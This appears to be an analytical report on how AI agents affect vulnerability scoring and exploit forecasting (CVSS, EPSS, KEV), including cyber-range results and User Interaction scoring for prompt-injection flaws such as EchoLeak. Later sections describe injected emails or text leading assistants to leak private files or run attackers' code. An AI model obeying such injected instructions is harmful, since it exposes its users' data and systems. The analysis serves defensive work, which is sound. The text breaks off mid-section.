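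Under CISA's table, that change would move the deadline for fixing an unexposed database server from the next upgrade to within 60 days if the flaw isn't in KEV. If the flaw is in KEV and gives an attacker total control, the deadline would fall from 14 days to 3, with a check for break-ins.

Chaining exploits also makes the "reliably" requirement harder to meet. If each exploit independently works 90% of the time, a chain of two works 81% of the time and a chain of five works 59% of the time.

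CISA publishes one answer per CVE, but the route to the database exists only in organisations that run both products and haven't fixed the entry flaw. That answer will be too strict for organisations without the exposed program if it is yes, or too lenient for those with it if it is no.

### Low-scored flaws in real chains

According to one argument, agents make single-flaw scores misleading because several minor flaws can add up to a critical result. Finding such combinations used to take scarce expertise, so teams could leave most minor flaws for later. If agents can search for combinations with little effort, waiting is no longer safe. This is why deSouza said the traditional concept of severity is shifting.

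There is good evidence that a low-scored flaw can be part of a serious attack. In the first week of October 2026, the security firm Volexity found an unidentified attacker breaking into a fully patched Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, which companies use to give staff remote access. The attacker had combined several flaws to take full control without logging in (Adair, 2026, *A Series of Unauthenticated Events*). Ivanti later repaired two more flaws from the attack (Kovacs, 2026, *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain*). *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026) reports that one of the two, CVE-2026-118527, scores just 4.3 and explains that it does little by itself and only for a user who has logged in.

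Under FIRST's rule, the whole chain would score 9.8 in version 3.1 or 9.3 in version 4.0 if no step needs a user's help or special conditions. Alum notes that many organisations reserve emergency repairs for flaws scored 7.0 or above, so they would leave the 4.3 flaw for later.

That policy might still have worked here once patches were available, because an attacker needs every flaw in the chain and patching any one of them breaks it. The Ivanti chain also included a login bypass and a remote code execution flaw, and flaws like those usually score high enough to be patched first. No ranking could have protected the first victims, because Ivanti hadn't yet released a patch.

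CISA added the two later flaws to KEV on 30 October, 17 days after Volexity published its account. It had announced one of them the day before and then briefly withdrawn it, according to Security NEXT's *「Ivanti Connect Secure」の脆弱性悪用で注意喚起* (2026). KEV's short repair deadlines can make up for a misleading score, but only after an attack.

It is much less certain how often low-scored flaws matter. Alum's company, Suriq, wrote about five flaws that attackers were exploiting or probing that week. Four had low scores, a Low rating from their maintainers, or no score. One of them, in VMware's ESXi server software, scored 2.7. Two flaws that scored 9.8 had no reported attacks. But this is one week's selection by a company that sells security monitoring, and Zero Day Clock's chart for a week in September showed the opposite pattern. A low score on an exploited flaw also doesn't prove that the attacker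 used it in a chain.

### How far agents get in multi-stage attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can carry out long attacks in simulated networks called "cyber ranges". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the spring 2026 results for two ranges, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest range so far.

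| Range | Simulated target | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system (7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security controls | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
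| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run doesn't count because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. If every step in a range were equally hard and independent, completing a 32-step range in 60% of runs would mean getting past each step 98.4% of the time (0.6^(1/32)). Completing a 7-step range in 30% of runs would mean getting past each step 84% of the time (0.3^(1/7)). The average step was therefore much harder for Mythos Preview in the shorter attack.

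Zero Energy is the best test of whether agents can find combinations, because AISI didn't plant a route through it and the agents had to discover their own, which they did without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may still fail sometimes, since a true success rate of 78% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the difference between the two is far too large to be luck. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

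These results are for models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so members of the public using the same models would probably achieve much less. Strong defences also stopped agents in other tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of the evasion tasks, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no success against fully hardened targets. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94% of Irregular's network attacks but none of Zero Energy, so success on easier networks is weak evidence of success on harder ones.

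AISI has also tested agents on a real system, its own cloud. One model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user access other users' data. The model usage cost under £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought routine review would probably have missed it. This is the most direct support for the claims about scarce expertise and cheap search, though it is only one case.

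The weakness in AISI's cloud was a misconfiguration, and nobody assigns CVEs or CVSS scores to one organisation's settings. Even perfect scores for every chain of CVEs would not have covered it. On its ranges, AISI counts the steps that agents complete. Those steps also need not be flaws with scores, so the results don't show how often agents combine Low and Medium flaws to reach a Critical result.

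So far, attackers seem to have little need for clever combinations of flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most incidents where AI models entered real systems during tests, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) also reports that the agents' tools in the attacks the NCSC described in November offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already get. An organisation with exposed passwords should fix those before worrying about chains of flaws, which matter more once the easy ways in are closed.

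### If every flaw could be a link

Raising the scores of minor flaws would make it harder to prioritize repairs, because almost any flaw could be part of some chain. If scorers gave each flaw the score of the worst chain it might join, the inner flaw at 8.5 and an entry flaw at 6.9 would both move to 9.3, and so would most other flaws that help an attacker get in or take control. A team with time for fifty repairs would then have thousands of flaws with the same score and no way to choose among them.

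Checking every combination by hand isn't practical either. An organisation with 1,000 unrepaired flaws has 499,500 possible pairs and almost a billion possible sequences of three. Most of these combinations don't work, because one flaw doesn't provide what the next one needs, but somebody has to rule them out.

FIRST's guidance already limits this kind of speculation, because analysts should score only a "reasonable, final outcome" that they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one of its examples, a flaw in a web server reveals the administrator's password to a remote attacker. The analyst should count the disclosure of the password but not what the attacker might do with it, since there may be nowhere to enter it. If a similar flaw reveals the password to somebody already logged in to the machine, that person can log in again as the administrator, so the analyst should count full control.

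The objection is a good reason not to raise base scores, which are supposed to hold in every organisation. It is a much weaker reason for an organisation not to adjust its own scores, because only some of the links in a possible chain will exist on its network. CVSS already allows such adjustments through its environmental metrics. A company that finds both of FIRST's example flaws on one machine could change the inner flaw's attack vector from Local to Network, its privileges from Low to None and its user interaction from None to Passive. That would raise the flaw's score from 8.5 to 8.7, and the company could undo the change after repairing the entry flaw. The entry flaw's impact should be adjusted similarly, which would raise its score from 5.3 to 8.7.

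### Rating whole attack paths

Some researchers rate the route to an attacker's goal instead of the flaws along it. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, do this with attack–defence trees in a case study of a healthcare assistant built on a language model. Each tree has an attacker's goal at the top, such as leaking patients' records, and the steps that lead to it below. Depending on how the steps are joined, the attacker needs any one of them, all of them, or all of them in a fixed order.

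Nagaraja and Bahsi assign each step the version 3.1 metrics for ease of attack, using values from a comparable CVE where one exists and stated assumptions otherwise. They combine these up the tree into a rating for each path. They assess damage only once, at the goal, so that a flaw that matters only for what it leads to isn't given a low impact. Defences change the metrics of particular steps, so one can recalculate the path's rating and compare the improvement with the cost.

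A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a system, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 20% of the time, and then needs a final step that works half the time. The chance of getting in is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 60%, and the chance of reaching the goal is 30%. Closing the easier entrance completely lowers the chance of reaching the goal to 10%. Leaving both entrances open but cutting the final step's success rate to 10% lowers it to 6%. In the healthcare case, different kinds of threats also converged on a few main paths and shared choke points, where one defence could weaken several attacks.

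However, the ratings in the healthcare case are not probabilities. They start from the version 3.1 formula, whose weights critics called unjustified, and combining several ratings can compound any error. The trees also include only the paths that the people drawing them think of. An agent found its own path through AISI's cloud, one that the engineers considered unintuitive and might well have left out of a tree.

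Commercial tools look for attack paths in an organisation's own scan results. Edgescan's *How Does Vulnerability Chaining Work?* (2026) describes one that finds combinations of flaws whose joint risk is materially higher than their separate scores indicate. Edgescan sells the tool, and its description is not evidence of how many real paths the tool finds or how many false ones it reports.

A path's rating applies to one network at one time. It can go out of date when somebody installs a program, changes a permission or repairs a link, so an organisation has to repeat the search. The need to repeat it was a strong objection to rating paths when each search took days of an expert's time. At £150 for a search like the one in AISI's cloud, a daily search would cost about £55,000 a year, and a monthly one £1,800. Defenders also have an advantage over attackers in using the results, because they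 can choose the link that is cheapest to repair.

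## Forecasting which vulnerabilities will be exploited

A team that can't repair every flaw can try to predict which ones attackers will exploit next. CVSS base scores predict this poorly, so many teams use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Because EPSS is trained on past attacks, its forecasts could become less accurate if AI agents change how attackers behave. So far in 2026, attackers have exploited more flaws, and more dangerous ones, but the evidence that they have become faster is mixed.

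### How EPSS works

EPSS estimates, for every published CVE, the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity against it in the next 30 days. If the probabilities are accurate, about 10 of every 100 CVEs that score 0.10 will show activity in that time. FIRST publishes the scores for free and updates them daily. Empirical Security, which generates the scores, also sells hourly updates, according to its *EPSS Models*.

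*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) describes how the model worked up to version 3. The model had several thousand inputs. A small number of security monitoring companies supplied its training data from sensors on their customers' networks, and the model learned which inputs tended to go with the attacks those sensors recorded.

The EPSS developers trained the model to predict recorded attacks but didn't use past attacks as inputs, so an attack on a flaw last week doesn't raise its score this week. When they did include past attacks, the model relied on them too much and became worse at predicting new ones. According to the EPSS documentation, evidence of exploitation should override the score.

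The model's scores are updated daily, but the way it calculates them changes only when the developers retrain it. If somebody publishes exploit code for a flaw today, the flaw's score can rise tomorrow. How much the exploit code raises the score depends on what the model learned the last time it was trained.

The current version of EPSS is 5, which Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* dates to 15 June 2026. It scores more than 318,000 CVEs, and the company says it detects dangerous exploit code better and produces more accurate probabilities. According to the company's *Latest version of the industry’s leading exploitation prediction model* (2026), it was trained partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but its training data cannot include attacks that haven't happened yet.

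### Coverage and efficiency

EPSS's developers judge it by coverage and efficiency, also known as recall and precision. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a team would have fixed by following the scores. Efficiency is the share of the vulnerabilities the team would have fixed that were exploited.

This example uses invented figures to show how the two measures work. Suppose there are 10,000 vulnerabilities and attackers will exploit 200 of them in the next 30 days.

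| What the team repairs | Repairs | Exploited flaws repaired | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 5,000 | 150 | 75% | 3% |
| Every flaw above a high EPSS threshold | 500 | 150 | 75% | 30% |
| Every flaw above a lower EPSS threshold | 1,500 | 180 | 90% | 12% |

Lowering the threshold catches more exploited flaws but leads to more repairs of flaws that are not exploited. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compares CVSS with EPSS at equal coverage, as in the first two rows, so the better method is the one that needs fewer repairs.

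Empirical Security reports a single score for version 5, which is higher when the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect model would score 1.0 and random guessing about 0.025. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, which is 23% higher. The score summarises the whole ranking, not the result at any one threshold, so the increase doesn't mean that a team needs 23% fewer repairs.

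Version 4 was also almost 14 months old by then, so some of the gap may come from its forecasts getting worse as attackers changed, rather than from improvements in version 5. Version 4's score on data from early 2025 would help to separate these causes and show how quickly the forecasts go out of date, but Empirical Security doesn't give it.

### Records of past exploitation

CISA's KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited and doesn't forecast which will be exploited next. According to Mell and Spring, a flaw qualifies only if it has a CVE, matters to US government systems or critical infrastructure, and has a patch or another remedy. Once listed, a flaw normally stays on the list for good. An unlisted flaw may still have been exploited, either without anyone noticing or against systems outside CISA's remit.

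CISA's KEV catalog omits many flaws that others have seen attacked. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys and watches them for attacks. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the decoys recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and that CISA had added only 12 of them to KEV.

Mell and Spring proposed a way to estimate what such lists miss, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). NIST published the proposal. LEV takes a flaw's old EPSS scores at 30-day intervals and works out the chance that attackers exploited it in at least one of those periods:

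LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the EPSS score at the start of the first period, p₂ at the start of the second, and so on. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion to its length. Three periods at 0.10 each give 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress add-on, never scored above 0.16 at the start of a period, but 20 periods of mostly low scores gave it a LEV of 0.70.

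A team can combine the three sources by taking the highest of a flaw's EPSS score, its LEV, and 1.0 if the flaw is in KEV. Mell and Spring advise against replacing KEV with LEV. Even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 would include at most 60% of the flaws in KEV.

"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" calls its LEV metric a lower bound because EPSS ignores past attacks, and attackers are more likely to exploit a flaw that has been exploited before. But LEV can also be much too high, because it treats each month as an independent chance of exploitation for every flaw. Suppose EPSS gives 1,000 flaws the same score of 0.05 every month, and attackers exploit the same 50 each month and no others. The scores would be accurate every month. But after 12 months, LEV would give each flaw a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, probability of having been exploited, which implies about 460 exploited flaws when the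 true number is 50.

Mell and Spring say that LEV's margin of error is unknown, and that testing it would require exploitation data that isn't public. LEV also inherits any errors in EPSS, so if AI makes EPSS's forecasts less accurate, LEV will become less accurate too.

### More exploited flaws

AI attackers could affect EPSS by exploiting more flaws, attacking sooner, or choosing different targets. The model can handle the first change most easily. If attackers in the earlier example exploited 400 flaws instead of 200 because every flaw's chance of exploitation doubled, the model would still rank the flaws correctly, but its probabilities would be half what they should be until it was retrained. A team repairing the same 500 flaws would still have 75% coverage, but it would miss 100 exploited flaws instead of 50.

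The most detailed recent figures are in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. It covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, and Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, report the main results:

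| Measure | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates High Risk | 28 | 75 |

Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. N-days are flaws that are already public and patched. Google attributes most of the growth to n-days, which attackers may be turning into exploits faster by using AI to analyse patches. Based on the monthly averages, n-days rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month, which is 60% of the total increase. But *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier review, counted 90 zero-days for 2025, or 7.5 a month. With that more precise figure, n-days account for only about half of the growth.

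The number of zero-days may also be starting to rise. There were 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of nine or ten a month from January to July. That brought the year's total to roughly 88 by the end of August. The record for a full year is 100, set in 2023, according to Charrier and colleagues.

The average flaw has not become more likely to be exploited. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google saw exploitation of 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The 127 flaws exploited in 2025 were about 0.26% of that year's CVEs. The 2026 figure will rise as attackers start exploiting flaws published in the summer, but so far exploitation has roughly kept pace with disclosure. VulnCheck found that exploitation had fallen behind. The number of flaws it newly recorded as exploited was 2.7% of the number of new CVEs in late 2023 and 1.4% in the first half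 of 2026.

These counts include only the exploitation that somebody detected, and they define exploitation in very different ways. Jacobs says the data behind version 4 of EPSS contained evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month, compared with Google's 18. EPSS counts activity against flaws of any age, including old ones that automated scanners keep trying. Google's increase could therefore be real but too small to notice in EPSS's training data.

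Google's September study also didn't establish how many of the attackers used AI. Google said only that it was "possible" they found AI tools more efficient for exploiting n-days. More direct evidence came in November, when Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that attackers were using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage break-ins.

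### Less time before an attack

EPSS is less useful against faster attacks. It forecasts whether a flaw will be exploited at any time in the next 30 days, so a flaw that attackers will use tomorrow can have the same score as one they will use in four weeks. It also scores only published CVEs, so it can't warn of an attack that comes before publication.

VulnCheck's figures show how often this matters. Of the 495 flaws it added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, these are the times from publication to the first evidence of exploitation:

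| Time after publication | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

For nearly a quarter of these flaws, even a perfect version of EPSS would have come too late to protect the first victims, though it could still have helped organisations that attackers hadn't reached yet.

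It is less clear whether attackers are getting faster. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck interprets this as a sign of faster exploitation. But the share of flaws exploited on or before publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were on the list within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024.

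The median includes flaws that had been public for years, so it can fall because fewer old flaws join the list, even if attackers reach new flaws no sooner. The steady number of attacks in the first month suggests that something like this explains part of the change. Better detection would also shorten the median, because VulnCheck measures the time until somebody first reports an attack.

Some vulnerabilities are exploited too quickly for most organisations to respond, whatever the median time to exploitation. An AI research agent called Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week.

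Retraining can partly adapt a forecasting model to faster attacks. If attackers often exploit a certain kind of flaw within days, the retrained model can give similar flaws a high score as soon as they are published. But it can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet. Public exploit code is a useful warning sign, but an attacker whose agent builds an exploit privately from a patch may never publish it. The tests on Firefox described earlier show that building exploits this way is now affordable.

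### A different mix of targets

EPSS is most vulnerable to a change in which flaws attackers choose. In the invented example, the team repaired 150 of the 200 exploited flaws by fixing the 500 with the highest scores. Suppose attackers replaced 60 of those 150 targets with flaws that the model ranked low. Coverage would fall from 75% to 45% and efficiency from 30% to 18%, but the total number of exploited flaws would still match the forecast, so checking only the total would not reveal the decline.

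In Google's figures, the flaws it rates High Risk rose from 22% of exploited flaws in 2025 to 53% in 2026, or from about 2.3 a month to 9.4. If these figures come from the same counts as the totals, all other exploited flaws stayed at 8.25 a month, and High Risk flaws account for the entire increase in the total.

This may make forecasting easier. Google's Kelli Vanderlee told Greig that a High Risk flaw has a notable, direct effect on security and no major obstacles to exploitation. Attackers can expect to exploit it reliably and usually on a wide scale. One would expect attackers to want such flaws, so a forecasting model should already rank many of them highly. The figures don't show attackers using AI to move towards obscure flaws. However, if Google's analysts sometimes raise a rating after an attack, some of the increase results from the exploitation itself.

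AI is also changing which flaws become public in the first place. Google compared flaws that it thinks AI probably discovered with the rest:

| Google's assessment | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Low Risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium Risk | 58% | 28% |

In both groups, about 3% of flaws are rated above Medium Risk. AI-discovered flaws are therefore more likely to be rated Medium Risk, but no more likely to be among the most dangerous. Google thinks the pattern mostly reflects researchers' choice of targets for their agents, which are often critical infrastructure. It also says that public data undercounts AI discoveries because CVE records have no standard way to mark them.

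VulnCheck found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, and considers this close to the 1.4% for all flaws. But the 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws, many of them years old, divided by the number of new CVEs. If most of the AI-discovered flaws are recent, a fairer comparison is with the roughly 200 flaws exploited within a month of publication, which were about 0.6% of new CVEs. AI-discovered flaws may therefore be more attractive to attackers than VulnCheck suggests, though 14 cases are too few to be sure.

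Retraining can adapt to a new mix if it lasts long enough and sensors detect it, but neither is guaranteed. The developers have to wait 30 days to learn whether a forecast was right, and they need many outcomes to learn a new pattern. New versions of EPSS have come out between 10 and 24 months apart. In the exploit tests described earlier, an open model matched the best restricted one after only six months. If attackers' preferences change as quickly as the models do, each version of EPSS will reflect the previous generation of attackers for much of the time it is in use.

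### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP flaws disclosed in October 2026 show how severity, forecasts and recorded exploitation can differ. The flaws scored 9.2, and details leaked before the planned announcement. The main dates come from Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) and *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) by CrowdSec, a security firm that pools attack reports from its customers' servers.

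| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec's firewall blocks an attempt on a customer's server |
| 21 October, 13:34 | CVE records appear |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| 25 October | CrowdSec has seen attempts from 1,187 internet addresses |
| 26 October | CrowdSec reports no mass exploitation |

EPSS could not have predicted the first attempts, because they came four days before there was a CVE to score. By the time the CVEs appeared, the correct forecast was close to 100%, and a team could have reached it without a statistical model, because exploitation activity had already begun and more was almost certain in the next 30 days.

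Even a forecast near 100% would have revealed little about the damage, because EPSS predicts exploitation activity, which includes failed attempts. CrowdSec said that no public exploit yet worked reliably on a default PHP installation. On the day of the fix, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found that reports didn't establish how many attacks had succeeded. The security firm watchTowr also saw attempts that day but didn't establish how many organisations attackers had broken into, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026).

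Arghire's article describes "mass activity" soon after the patches, which seems to contradict CrowdSec. Both can be right if many people tried to exploit the flaws and few succeeded, which would fit CrowdSec's numbers. About 130 new addresses appeared each day from Friday to Sunday, a steady rate, so roughly 800 of the 1,187 must have appeared by the end of Thursday. If attackers had been using a reliable exploit to spread from server to server, the daily number would probably have grown.

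The severity score accurately reflected what a successful attack could do, but it was less useful for judging how many attacks would succeed in the first week, because it was calculated for an attacker with a working exploit. CISA still treated the flaws as exploited when it set the repair deadline described earlier.

The alarm may have been justified even though exploitation was low. The flaws set off mass patching worldwide, as *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes, and this left attackers with fewer targets. CrowdSec's counts also stop after five days, so they don't show whether a reliable exploit appeared in November.

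### Flaws in AI agents

Flaws in AI software appear in these records. Google counted 2,076 disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Of those disclosed in 2026, 782 were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Langflow and Flowise, and 212 were in software that runs models.

Far fewer attacks have been confirmed. Mascellino reports that Google has confirmed exploitation of only a handful of flaws and has not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. VulnCheck lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products for the first half of 2026, 6% of its total, and its decoys recorded attacks on 10 of them. Attackers who broke in through two Langflow flaws stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. CISA had added neither flaw to KEV when VulnCheck published its report.

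Those Langflow attacks look much like attacks on any other exposed server. VulnCheck doesn't say how many of the 28 flaws involved prompt injection. Prompt injection attacks could easily be missing from the data, for three reasons.

- **No CVE.** Markovic notes that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI in their own services without requesting a CVE. If they do the same for flaws in their agents, those flaws can't have an EPSS score or enter KEV.
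- **No detection.** Network sensors are good at recognising requests that match a known exploit. An injected instruction can arrive as ordinary text in an email, and the agent then acts through accounts that it is allowed to use.
- **No match to a flaw.** An investigator who finds that an agent has sent out private files may not be able to tell which flaw was responsible, or whether the agent simply made a mistake.

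Retraining would make this problem worse, because flaws exploited in undetected attacks would be labeled as unexploited in the training data. Suppose attackers exploit 20 of 100 prompt injection flaws in a month and the sensors detect attacks on only 2 of them. A retrained model would learn to give similar flaws a score of about 0.02, when the true chance is 0.20. The developers' tests would miss the error because the test data would come from the same sensors.

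A low EPSS score for a flaw in a web server is therefore better evidence of safety than the same score for a flaw in an agent. To fix this, EPSS's developers would need records from agents, such as what text an agent read and which tools it then used. Until they have such data, teams that run agents will have to judge an agent's flaws mainly by what the agent can do.

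## User interaction when the user is an AI agent

Without good exploitation data for agents, teams have to rely more on severity scores. For prompt injection, the score depends partly on the User Interaction metric, which records whether a person has to take part in the attack. FIRST wrote the metric for people who open files, visit websites and answer security prompts, but agents now open files and visit websites themselves.

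### What counts as user interaction

In version 4.0, the metric records whether "a human user, other than the attacker" must participate, in the wording that CERT/CC's *User Interaction* reproduces. It has three values:

| Value | What the human has to do | Examples from FIRST |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The attacker sends packets to the target |
| Passive | Something limited and involuntary, without actively subverting a protection | Using a website that displays planted malicious content; running an application that calls a planted program |
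| Active | Something specific and conscious, or something that subverts a protection | Importing a file in a specific manner; accepting or dismissing a security prompt |

CVSS version 3.1 had only two User Interaction values, None and Required, and referred to "a user" without specifying "human". In its glossary for version 4.0, FIRST defines a user as "an authorized human person" and also defines an attacker as a person.

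Under the definition, the rating also depends on whether a separate user "(or user-initiated process)" must participate. The phrase in parentheses makes more sense if it covers only processes that a person starts during the attack, such as the application that calls a planted program. An agent that somebody has set to work also sounds like a user-initiated process, but somebody started every web server too, and if that were enough, hardly any flaw could be rated None.

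### User, component or tool?

Suppose an AI assistant manages someone's email. An attacker sends a message containing instructions, and the assistant reads it and sends private files to the attacker. The user interaction value depends on whether the scorer considers the assistant a user.

The assistant is arguably a user because it does what the user used to do. It opens the mail with the owner's permission, the message deceives it much as a phishing email deceives an employee, and it may refuse to comply. On this view, its participation counts as user interaction, so the User Interaction value is Passive, or Active if the assistant must do something specific. In CVSS 3.1, the value would be Required.

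Counting an AI agent as the user conflicts with the word "human" in the metric's definition. It would also mean that a vendor could replace a person with software that reads every message on arrival, and the flaw would keep the lower score it received for requiring that person's involvement. FIRST wants the metric to show whether an attack can succeed "solely at the will of the attacker". If the assistant reads everything, the attacker sets the time of the attack by choosing when to send the message.

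Scorers can instead treat the assistant as part of the vulnerable system. Like a mail server, it is a program that processes input, and nobody counts a mail server's handling of a message as user interaction. The value is then None unless a human also has to do something. The exact boundary of the vulnerable system hardly matters for this metric, because the model, the email account and the program around them are all non-human.

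The assistant can also look like the attacker's tool, but only after it has read the message. It then acts as a confused deputy, carrying out the attacker's instructions with its owner's permissions. Counting its actions as the attacker's gives a rating of None. When an attacker plants code in a website, the visitor's browser similarly runs the attacker's code, yet FIRST rates most such flaws Passive because a person has to visit the site.

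Treating the assistant as a component fits CVSS version 4.0 best. The scorer can then ignore what the assistant does and ask what a human has to do for the attack to work.

None of FIRST's examples for the metric involves an agent, but they suggest these values:

| What happens | Closest example from FIRST | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the content unprompted, for instance because a stranger submitted it to an automated process | Sending packets to a target | None |
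| A person asks a general question and the agent finds the content while answering | Using a website with planted content | Passive |
| A person asks the agent to read a particular page or file | Using a website with planted content | Passive |
| A person has to paste in a particular piece of text | Submitting a specific string to a web application | Active |
| A person has to approve the harmful action | Accepting a security prompt | Active |

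The general question is the most arguable of these cases. One could score it None because the person asking has no contact with the attacker and does nothing unusual, and the attacker only has to wait for someone to use the assistant normally. The argument against None is that visiting a compromised website counts as user interaction, even though the visitor does nothing unusual either.

### EchoLeak

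EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, let an outsider obtain private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces both the CVE record and the NVD's assessment. Microsoft and the NVD chose these values under version 3.1:

| Scorer | Attack vector | Attack complexity | Privileges required | User interaction | Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score |
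|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Network | Low | None | None | Changed | High | Low | None | 9.3 |
| NVD | Network | Low | None | None | Unchanged | High | None | None | 7.5 |

Both scorers chose None for user interaction. They disagree about whether the harm spread past the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could alter anything, and neither gives a reason in the record.

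A User Interaction value of None may be wrong for CVE-2025-32711. According to a social media post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, the malicious email sits unread "until someone asks the assistant a routine question". The post is weak evidence, but if it is right, a human has to do something before the attack works. User Interaction would then be Passive in CVSS 4.0, and it would be Required in CVSS 3.1, going by FIRST's decision to rate planted website code that way.

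An attack can work without a click and still need somebody to use the assistant, so the usual description of EchoLeak as a "zero-click" flaw doesn't settle whether it requires user interaction. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks in which data leaks when somebody clicks a link.

Microsoft gave another information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot the same vector and score as EchoLeak, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). So its choice of None for EchoLeak was probably deliberate.

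### Coding assistants

Microsoft scored its coding assistants differently. CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio and let an attacker run code on a developer's machine. Microsoft's advisory, available in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025), gives the flaw a score of 7.8. Microsoft set the attack vector to Local, attack complexity to Low, privileges required to None, user interaction to Required and scope to Unchanged. It rated the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts High.

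This time Microsoft explained its scores. It set User Interaction to Required because exploitation "requires that a user trigger the payload in the application". It set Attack Vector to Local because the attack takes place on the victim's own machine, even though the attacker may be far away.

Microsoft also set User Interaction to Required for two later flaws in GitHub Copilot and the Visual Studio Code editor. One let an attacker run code and scored 8.0, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-64660* (2025). The other existed because the software did not properly check the AI's output, and it scored 5.0, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-62453* (2025).

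A reasonable explanation for the contrast with EchoLeak is that email arrives whether or not anyone wants it, while a developer usually chooses which project to open. But if someone had to ask Copilot a question before EchoLeak worked, that person also triggered the payload, and Microsoft's reason for choosing Required would apply to both vulnerabilities.

Cursor, a competing code editor built around an AI agent, had a similar flaw in the same summer. Under CVE-2025-54135, injected text could lead the agent to run an attacker's code "without user approval", as NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* puts it. GitHub, which issued the CVE, and the NVD both scored it:

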